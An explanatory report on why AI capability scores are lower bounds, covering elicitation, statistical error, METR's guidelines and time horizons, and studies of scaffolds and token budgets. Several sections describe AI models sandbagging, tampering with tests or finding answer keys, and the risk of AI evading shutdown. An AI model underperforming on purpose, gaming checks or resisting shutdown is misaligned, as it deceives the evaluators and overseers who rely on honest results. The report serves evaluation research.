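# Reporting AI capability scores as lower bounds: conditions, elicitation effort and trend estimates

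## What a capability score claims, and when it is a lower bound

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests to compare models, to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, and to estimate how fast the technology is advancing. The results usually reach the public as one figure per model, such as 70% on a set of programming tasks or a "time horizon" of five hours. That figure depends on the test conditions as well as the model, so changing the conditions can greatly change the same model's score. Evaluators therefore often describe a score as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this well and perhaps better. This description is sometimes right, but it fails more easily than it seems to and supports fewer conclusions than people draw from it.

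In an invented example, a laboratory wants to know how well a language model repairs software. Its staff assemble a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. This one has 100 small programs, each with a fault, a written description of the problem, and hidden tests that pass only when the fault is gone. A language model on its own only produces text, so the staff connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it open files, run commands and read the results in a loop. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. The staff also set a token budget of 200,000, which limits how many tokens the agent may read and produce on one attempt. Tokens are the units in which language models read and write, each a short word or a piece of a long one.

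The agent repairs 58 of the 100 programs. Someone reads the records of the 42 failures and finds that the agent was still working when the budget ran out in 15 of them, and never ran the program to check its repair in several others. The staff raise the budget to a million tokens and add an instruction to check repairs. They try both changes on a separate practice set, then run the benchmark again. The same model now scores 70.

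Elicitation is the work of trying to get a trained model's best performance through prompting, tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning or repeated attempts. The protocol is the full list of choices behind a score, including the budget, scaffold, number of attempts and scoring rule. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes generation limits that cut off a valid response before it reaches its answer, and answer-extraction programs that give different scores to identical text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models and benchmarks on one scale, warns that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the computing used per task, and that test set-ups often differ from those of deployed products. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about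 a testing configuration".

### Capability as a maximum over protocols

Write S(m, e) for the true success rate of model m under protocol e, averaged over a defined population of tasks and over the randomness of individual runs. The laboratory's 70% is an estimate of this quantity. Capability at cost c is then the best true success rate that any affordable protocol would give:

C(m, c) = max S(m, e), over all protocols e that cost at most c

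If the laboratory's protocol costs no more than c per task, it is one of the protocols over which C(m, c) is the maximum, so S(m, e) ≤ C(m, c). The score is a lower bound however good the elicitation was, but careless elicitation makes the bound looser.

All the protocols being compared must share one valid definition of success. Otherwise, a protocol whose scoring rule passes everything would get the highest score. Cost here means the cost of running the agent on a task. It excludes the staff time spent finding a good protocol, which is elicitation effort, and evaluators should report both with a result. C can never fall as c rises, because an evaluator with a large budget can always use a cheaper protocol. This holds even though a particular agent may do worse with more tokens (it might undo a correct repair). A capability curve, which plots the score against the token budget, is an attempt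 to trace part of C.

Nobody can compute the maximum, because the list of possible protocols has no end and people keep inventing new ones. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a system that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much. When it fails, either the model lacks the ability or the evaluators did not bring it out, and no principled method tells these apart. The model may later succeed with a new scaffold, further fine-tuning, or material in its prompt that teaches the missing skill. It may also have failed because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

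Their best evidence is a case from computer security. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities (faults that let an attacker write past the end of a program's memory). Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original 5% was a valid lower bound on the model's capability, but as an upper bound it was too low by a factor of at least 14.

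The argument is strongest against ceilings stated without a cost or a user. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of a model if they were better than any attacker at eliciting its dangerous abilities. Access to a version without safety training, for example, might give them that advantage, as long as nobody steals the weights. In the notation above, the evaluators would be claiming that their search covered every protocol an attacker could find and had the resources to use. That is an empirical claim about skill and effort, and a low score supports it better after months of expert elicitation than after an afternoon. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations come close to meeting this standard. They are even more pessimistic about a system acting on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester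 had managed to elicit.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses "upper bound" to mean agents' best-case performance with generous resources and some human help. In this report's terms, an observed best case is still a lower bound on C.

### Four claims that share a number

When a headline gives a model 70%, readers tend to take away several statements at once. They need quite different evidence.

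| Claim | Formal version | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model did this | At least one genuine success | A record of the run, checked for help and shortcuts |
| It can do this at this cost | C(m, c) ≥ x | A success rate with its error, a sound scorer, the protocol and its cost |
| It cannot do more | C(m, c) ≤ x | Grounds for thinking that no affordable protocol does better |
| Models are improving at this rate | The change in C(m, c) per year is r | Comparable elicitation for every model, and a scale on which differences have a meaning |

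Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention, for about $1,000. Development cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. The experiment shows that this is possible, which gives app stores reason to prepare for it. But one success in one attempt is very weak evidence about the success rate, because the 95% lower limit on the underlying rate is 5%. Kapoor and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reporting a best case together with measures such as success per dollar or the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

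Lower bounds are weakest as evidence for rates of improvement. Suppose last year's model scored 50% and this year's scores 70%, and both scores are true lower bounds. The 20-point difference is not a lower bound on the improvement. If poor elicitation lowered last year's score by 15 points and this year's by only 5, capability rose from 65% to 75%, and half of the apparent progress came from better elicitation. The difference can just as easily understate the improvement. To measure a rate accurately, the shortfall must be the same at both dates. This is a weaker requirement than a small shortfall, but someone has to check it. The same condition applies to every doubling time fitted to such scores.

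Even if every model's score fell short by the same amount, the scale would still be a problem. Gregory Lewis argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that benchmark scores rank models without measuring the distances between them. A small increase in score might reflect a very large gain in capability or almost none. If so, the scores can't be used to settle questions such as whether progress is accelerating. Even the ranking needs statistical testing. In a public comparison of several models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

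### How the bound fails

The inequality S(m, e) ≤ C(m, c) holds by definition, but S(m, e) is a true rate and the laboratory has only a measured score. If the measured score is higher than S(m, e), it may also exceed C(m, c), in which case it is not a lower bound on C(m, c).

Chance alone can push a measured score above the true success rate. For a pass-or-fail benchmark with n independent tasks and a success rate p, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an agent that repairs 70 of 100 programs, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 points. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 1.645 standard errors below the score, at about 62%. The result therefore supports the claim that the agent can repair at least 62% of such programs, but not the claim that it can repair at least 70%.

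*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects to this textbook calculation for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, because it relies on an approximation that holds for large samples. The objection makes little difference in the example, where Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for small samples, also gives 62%. It matters for scores near 0% or 100%. For an agent that passed all 100 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero and a lower limit of 100%, which is absurd. The exact limit is about 97%.

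A more serious problem is that tasks are seldom independent. If the 100 faulty programs are really ten variants each of ten faults, they give the laboratory less information than 100 unrelated programs would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) compared the naive standard error with one that allows for such clusters, on the same data, and found that the second could be more than three times as large. Tripling the error in the example would reduce the lower limit from 62% to 47%. Rerunning the same tasks adds less information than running new ones, because repeated runs often give the same result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined data from METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI agents work on their own. It found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task, the runs either all passed or all failed. A fit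 that treats the runs as independent predicts about 60%.

Leaked answers raise scores, and error bars don't show the effect. Kapoor and colleagues note that test questions often end up in training data, directly or as close paraphrases. Suppose the training data had included 20 of the 100 programs, with their repairs, and the model passed all 20. Then it passed 50 of the 80 programs that were new to it, so 62.5% is the relevant score for faults it has not seen.

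A scorer that rejects correct answers lowers the score, which remains a valid but looser lower bound. Accepting wrong answers raises the score and invalidates the bound. For example, if the hidden tests pass one in ten wrong repairs, a score of 70% corresponds to a true rate of about 67%. Agents that tamper with the tests or find the answer key also produce false passes, and evaluators have to look for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a search using language models, keywords and human reading, after which several reviewers settle the doubtful runs.

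Because capability is a maximum, a conscientious evaluator may try ten scaffolds and report the best score, but that score tends to be too high. Suppose all ten scaffolds are equally good and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the best score overstates the true rate by about 4.6 points on average. Subtracting the usual margin to get a 95% lower limit does not fix this. The chance that all ten lower limits are at or below the true rate is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so a limit computed from the best score alone is too high about 40% of the time.

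Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Martian, encountered this bias on a larger scale in *The Capability Frontier*. They estimated the best performance available at each cost from 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, assuming an ideal selector that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right. With at most ten runs per question and model, the uncorrected calculation inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. Their approximate formula for the bias is σ√(2 ln L / G) for L equally good candidates with G runs each, so the bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with more runs. The formula overestimates the bias for short lists, and for the ten scaffolds it would give 6.4 points instead of 4.6. Their headline result, that picking the best answer across models and runs removes 82% of errors, also assumes a judge that never errs and costs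 nothing, so it is an upper limit on what selection could add rather than a gain users could count on.

The bias comes from picking among noisy measurements after the fact, so it can be avoided by choosing the protocol on one set of tasks and scoring it on another. METR selects and adjusts its scaffold on a small development set, then runs it on a separate, larger test set, six times per task. A protocol can still allow the agent several attempts at each task. An agent that makes ten attempts and can tell for itself which one worked is following a protocol that uses more compute and has its own true success rate.

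Finally, a score may not be a lower bound for tasks unlike those tested. S and C are both defined over the same population of tasks, so the inequality between them doesn't apply to any other. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test set. One may expect it to answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from a test set. The score could overstate the system's performance in real attacks, but it could also understate it, since an open setting may allow approaches that the test ruled out.

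Success rates can differ widely between tasks within one organisation. OpenAI's coding agents now complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of models but 25% for writing the code that serves them to users, so 46% is not a safe lower bound for serving code. Success may generalise even less well to tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

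### Time horizons at 50% and at 80%

METR's best-known measure avoids percentages on a benchmark and expresses capability as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that ranged from a second to 30 hours of human work. They paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each one; for some they relied on estimates. Agents attempted each task about eight times. To each agent's passes and failures the researchers then fitted a curve:

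P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. This length is measured in human time, not the agent's working time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

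Any other threshold follows from the same two numbers. For 80%, set σ(x) = 0.8, which requires x = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Then β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4, and solving for t gives

t₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1, and the gap widens as the curve gets flatter. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

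Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example. In December 2025, METR used its original suite of tasks to put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, rounds to 4 hours 50 minutes. The 80% horizon was 27 minutes, nearly eleven times shorter. The formula then gives a β of about 0.58, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. Neither horizon describes the present state of the field, because METR has since moved to a larger suite and published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

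The choice of threshold also affects how much progress appears. For GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. Both comparisons are correct readings of METR's fits, but some of the contrast may be noise in the slopes. Nguyen and Fithian report that a version with one slope, β, shared by all AIs predicts unseen results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Under a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model.

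"Half the time" is an average across tasks. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a particular two-hour task is therefore mostly uncertain about which group it belongs to. The human times also come from people new to the code. In an experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, so a horizon of several hours based on contractors' times may be well under an hour based on maintainers' times.

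A time horizon can be a lower bound in the same sense as a percentage. If one protocol does at least as well as another at every task length, its true success curve crosses 50% at the same length or a longer one, so the other protocol's horizon is a lower bound on its horizon. Fitted curves follow this rule only approximately, because a single straight line in log time is fitted to short and long tasks together. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AIs hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a doubling time treats every doubling as an equal gain in ability, and the gains need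 not be equal.

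## METR's 2024 guidelines on how much elicitation is enough

Developers who test a model before release usually hope to show that it cannot do something dangerous, but a lower bound on its capability cannot establish this. In March 2024 METR published guidelines on how hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities, alongside an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm by acting on its own. The guidelines were an early attempt to justify concluding from a model's failure at a task that it probably cannot do it. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way or tested its expectations about the categories of failure by experiment.

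METR's guidelines aim for a score that reflects what someone could get out of the model with a moderate amount of further work. People who steal the model, or the developer's own staff, might fine-tune it (train it further on examples of a task), and users of a released model will try many prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, which is harder to hide if evaluators try to raise the score. Evaluators can't do all the work that thousands of other people might eventually do, so METR asks them to do some of it and to judge from the remaining failures how much more the score could easily be raised.

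### Three kinds of failure

Evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, then give it the best scaffold available, with at least a command line, room to reason and some way of handling long tasks. If they have several versions of the agent, they use the highest-scoring one. They run it on a development set of tasks, read the records of the failed runs, fix what they can and repeat. They may stop when they have dealt with every spurious failure and all the other major types, or with the five most important causes if new types keep appearing. They run the separate test set only after this, and how they treat a failed run there depends on why it failed.

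| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits its answer unchecked, with plenty of its token budget left | Fix the fault and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to cure such failures on the development set |
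| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to cure it on the development set and leave what remains as a failure |

A failure is spurious if an easy fix would work on nearly any set of tasks. Examples include software bugs and refusals on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning removes. A failure is a tradeoff if fixing it for one kind of task may hurt performance on another. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, though one may exist. The label depends on what evaluators know how to fix at the time, so a better scaffold can later turn a real failure into a spurious one.

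In August 2024 METR applied this sorting to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classed 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. It then repaired one common mistake, a sudden jump to a conclusion that the earlier reasoning didn't support. In ten failed runs, staff went back to the point of the jump, sampled new actions from the model until one avoided the mistake, and let the run continue. Four of the ten runs succeeded, and three of the other six got stuck repeating the same action.

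### An invented example with 40 failed runs

Suppose evaluators run an agent once on each of 100 test tasks, and it completes 60. They sort the 40 failed runs into 20 spurious failures, 18 real ones and 2 tradeoffs, roughly the proportions METR found for GPT-4o. The 18 real failures still count as failures, and so do the 2 tradeoffs, because the evaluators have already tried to fix tradeoffs on the development set. They repair the faults behind the 20 spurious failures and rerun those tasks. Eight now succeed and 12 fail again, this time for real reasons. The reported score rises from 60% to 68%.

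If the evaluators had counted all 20 spurious failures as successes, which the guidelines also permit, they would have reported 80%. This assumes that the agent would have got everything else right, which GPT-4o did not do in most of its patched runs.

Even 68% may be too high, because only the failed runs got a second attempt. If the agent's success rate on those 20 tasks was already 40% before the repair, about eight would have passed on a rerun without it. The evaluators could check this by rerunning the failures unrepaired. Running the repaired agent on all 100 tasks would be better, because the score would then come from a single protocol and so, allowing for chance, be an ordinary lower bound.

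METR deliberately designed its rules to push scores upwards. Evaluators may repair any spurious failure, but they may alter and rerun a suspicious success only if the code has a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier. Without this restriction, a developer could explain away inconvenient successes. Overestimating a model is the safer mistake when evaluators are testing whether it lacks a dangerous ability, but an overestimate invalidates a claim that the model has that ability.

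### Checks, declarations and the safety margin

The guidelines list reasons to distrust a result. Success should fall as tasks get harder. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and occasional success on very hard ones suggests lucky guesses. Widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that its instructions are ambiguous or that something keeps crashing. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, its makers have probably fitted it too closely to the development tasks. If excluding or redoing faulty runs significantly lowers the total, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

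Evaluators should also run the whole procedure on a well-known reference model, such as GPT-4, and check whether the score is reasonable. As a harder, optional check, METR suggests running the procedure on a model trained to act less capable than it is. A good procedure should recover that model's full score.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might bring a large gain within a week. The declaration means only that no known approach would predictably do so, and METR recommends testing it later by having another team try. In its example protocol, METR (2024) suggests that a month of trying without much improvement is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and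 general progress with agents may later make the same gains easy.

A safety margin is meant to cover capabilities that the evaluators did not find. They add an allowance for further elicitation or training to the measured score, compare the total with the danger threshold, and state that they believe the margin is sufficient. METR did not specify how large the margin should be, but in a companion experiment METR (2024) measured how much further training and elicitation had improved GPT-4's performance. On 195 moderately easy tasks, the raw model in a simple scaffold succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's later training raised the rate to 30%. METR's additions, which included better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions, raised it to 38%.

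METR took this as tentative evidence that a competently fine-tuned model is hard to improve dramatically, though it expected "substantial headroom" to remain. Its 8-point gain was not statistically significant, which is a reason to use a larger margin. If a roughly symmetrical 95% interval around 8 points includes zero, it also includes 16, so the data are compatible with a gain twice as large. METR also did not try some obvious techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service. With a 16-point margin, the evaluators in the invented example would compare 84% with their threshold instead of 68%.

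### Claims of inability

The example protocol contains one concrete claim about what a low score would rule out. It sorts tasks into seven levels by the time they take a person. The lowest level covers one to four minutes, and each level above covers times four times as long. Adding up the agent's average success rate at each level gives a total L, which the protocol converts into hours:

H = 4^L / 60

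An agent that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels, and on none at higher levels, has L = 3.34 and H of about 1.7 hours. H predates METR's fitted 50% time horizon and may differ from it. METR judged that a model with H below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through autonomous action, even if its effective training compute were further scaled up by as much as four times. METR called this very conservative and said that it could not yet defend a fuller set of thresholds.

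Six months later METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The models did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR said that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

In November 2025 METR made a safety argument about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and models that might follow it within six months. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so METR could not argue that it failed at hour-long work. METR argued instead that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for AI to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to acquire resources and evade shutdown on its own. From the past growth of OpenAI's horizons, it projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, assuming that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing would break the trend.

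This claim also depended on OpenAI's assurances to METR that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically and had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR did not verify these assurances independently. It read failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were broken. Excluding seven of the broken tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failures, the same problem as in the invented example. The horizon of the earlier GPT-5 also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change.

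METR's later *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers also show whether their internal agents could cause serious harm unnoticed, and how much automation is speeding up their own research.

### Redwood Research's upper bound

METR starts from a measured score and adjusts it upwards. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, instead defines a capability evaluation as a way to produce an upper bound for a particular model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) a coding model puts into a company's software each month. Such a bound is easier to establish than a limit on everything the model could ever do, because evaluators need to consider only the people and inputs the model will encounter in that deployment.

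For misuse by people, Redwood sets much the same condition as Barnett and Thiergart, that the red team must be at least as capable as the real attackers. Redwood suggests that 100 full-time contractors would probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might use a model but would not outmatch the whole open-source community. The comparison also goes out of date as scaffolds and training methods improve. A developer can repeat the evaluation and respond to the results, as long as nobody has stolen or published the model.

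A model might also do worse in testing than in deployment without any skilled attacker, for instance because it sandbags. Evaluators can fine-tune it on tasks like those in the test to remove the underperformance. Redwood points out that this works only if the model underperforms on the training tasks too, if the training penalises it for doing so, and if the training removes the behaviour.

Any of these assumptions can be false. If evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and train on five, the model may underperform on only one of the other five. Human demonstrations may teach a worse strategy than the model's own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to imitate people might hold them back. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, a model could avoid trying the strategies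 that the training would reinforce. Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and recommends testing elicitation methods on models that researchers have deliberately made to underperform.

### Tests on models with hidden abilities

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation methods on language models trained to hide abilities that the researchers could reveal at will, so they knew what a successful method should recover. Some models were of a standard type, and others were of a new type designed to resist elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden abilities of both types, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the new type. Combining methods seemed to help, and the paper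 recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

An evaluator who used only prompting would have wrongly concluded that the hidden programming ability was absent. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of inability than a low score after prompting alone.

Later work has found steering more effective in some cases. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), steering still did poorly, recovering at most 25% of the lost accuracy, while an addition to the prompt recovered 83%. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) changed the method by setting an internal signal to the value it takes when the model answers honestly, instead of nudging it in some direction. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance in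 eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning. On three models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It also worked on programming tasks for three models specialised in code, but it was unreliable on a general model and failed on the more resistant type.

The method needs a record of the same model answering honestly, which an evaluator may not have. *Activation Flow* (2026) instead uses correct answers to 40 questions. It raised the average accuracy of six models from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning and 92% for the honest versions. But steering requires access to a model's internals, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) observes that evaluators with that access can already fine-tune. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes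 supervised fine-tuning as a strong approach and the most widely adopted. Steering gives evaluators with access to internals a second check that takes few resources, but it does not help those who can only send prompts.

Le and colleagues adopt the view that altering a model's internals gives an estimate nearer to an upper bound. The resulting score is still a lower bound on capability, as any observed best case is. It is an upper bound on performance in deployment only if nobody there can get more out of the model, and tests on specially trained models cannot show that. As Redwood Research notes, these tests can only check whether a method recovers performance that researchers have already observed, so a method that passes all of them may still miss an ability that nobody has seen.

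## A UK AI Security Institute study of scores at larger token budgets

Evaluators can sometimes raise a model's score without changing the model, by letting it work for longer. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a study of how much this adds. AISI ran six models on five public benchmarks with unusually large token budgets and recorded how the scores grew during the runs. It also reused older runs on cybersecurity tasks. Extra tokens raised scores a lot on some benchmarks and almost not at all on others. The models also scored higher when they were allowed to answer more than once, but those gains are harder to interpret as lower bounds.

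### How the runs worked

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, all since superseded. The benchmarks were:

- FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems (12 in this study)
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many academic fields (100)
- HealthBench, medical questions with a physician-written marking scheme for each (100, from the hard subset)
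- SWE-Bench Pro, programming problems from real software projects (100)
- TerminalBench, tasks for an agent working at a command line (just over 80)

Every model used the same simple scaffold, which alternated reasoning with actions. When a conversation grew too long, the scaffold summarized the earlier part so a run could continue for millions of tokens. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the model to refine it or try a different approach, then submit again.

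Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In the no-feedback condition, it received the same acknowledgement whether its answer was right or wrong. In the other, which the researchers call oracle feedback, it was told whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A run ended when the budget ran out, when the model kept submitting equivalent answers, or, with oracle feedback, when it got the task fully right.

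From these runs the researchers drew capability curves. Let sᵢ be the best score that run i ever achieved, and κᵢ the number of tokens it had used when it first achieved it. The run's contribution at budget t is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose that four runs have a budget of 10 million tokens each. One finds the right answer after 400,000 tokens, another after 3 million, another after 8 million, and the last never does. The curve stands at 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. It can never fall, because a run keeps credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

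A curve of this kind takes its low-budget scores from the early parts of long runs. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026) points out that these scores match those from separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects to have. A person works differently with a day to finish a job than with a week. An agent that knows it has only a million tokens might submit sooner and score higher at that budget than the curve indicates. The curve would then overstate the gain from extra tokens. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

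### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To measure the gain from larger budgets, the researchers compared each model's score at the tested cap with its score at the budget that published evaluations typically use. Where published budgets vary, they used the top of the range. The last column of the table gives the mean gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the gap between the two budgets varies greatly.

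| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested cap | Mean gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | 9.3 ± 12.0 | 4.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The rates for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are rough because their usual limits apply only to the tokens a model writes, while the caps also count the tokens it reads.

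TerminalBench's small gain of 1.3 points is misleading because its budget rose by only 37%. That rate corresponds to about 9 points for a tenfold increase, not far below the figure for FrontierMath. Only SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench were close to flat. Each gained 0.3 points, although SWE-Bench Pro's budget nearly doubled and HealthBench's rose more than 600-fold.

The figures after the ± signs show how much the gains varied between models. On Humanity's Last Exam this spread is larger than the mean, partly because, without feedback, all three GPT models stopped improving before the usual budget while the Claude models kept improving past it. The 9.3-point average therefore describes neither family well. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points equals 1.4 of the 12 problems, and the newer models may have been trained on some of these public problems.

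AISI's blog post about the research, *More compute, more capability*, seems inconsistent with the study. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, naming TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The study's gains on those benchmarks were 1.3 and 0.3 points.

Most of the difference comes from the token budget at which each comparison starts. Published evaluations of these benchmarks limit time or the number of steps, so the researchers used their own runs to convert those limits to tokens. The limits came to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and between 0.5 and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The blog post starts near the bottom of both ranges, and the study's table starts at the top. On SWE-Bench Pro, the blog's entire increase occurs within budgets that some published evaluations already allow. The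 25% therefore measures the gain from raising a small budget, while the study's figures measure the gain from raising one that is already large.

The blog post also leaves unclear whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. The average score on the two benchmarks at the caps was about 66%, so the score at 1 million tokens would have been about 41% if the increase was in percentage points and 53% if it was relative. A relative increase is more likely, because the post also gives a rise of about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million tokens. A 22-point rise would be hard to reconcile with the study's 9.3-point rise over a range that starts at only 64,000 tokens. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reported the 25% but not the small gains above the largest usual budgets.

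### Testing for a plateau

A curve that is still climbing at the cap suggests that a larger budget would raise the score again. To check for this, the researchers measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score in per cent. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If a score rises from 57% at 5 million tokens to 60% at 10 million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The 60% is then a lower bound, because the model would probably score higher with a larger budget. At the same rate, it would reach 70% at 100 million tokens. The researchers treated anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau. For example, a rise from 60% to 60.2% over one doubling counts as a plateau because g is about 0.7.

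By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens but had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, levelled off early, while most later models were still improving at large budgets. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. Results on AISI's cyber tasks mostly resembled those on TerminalBench.

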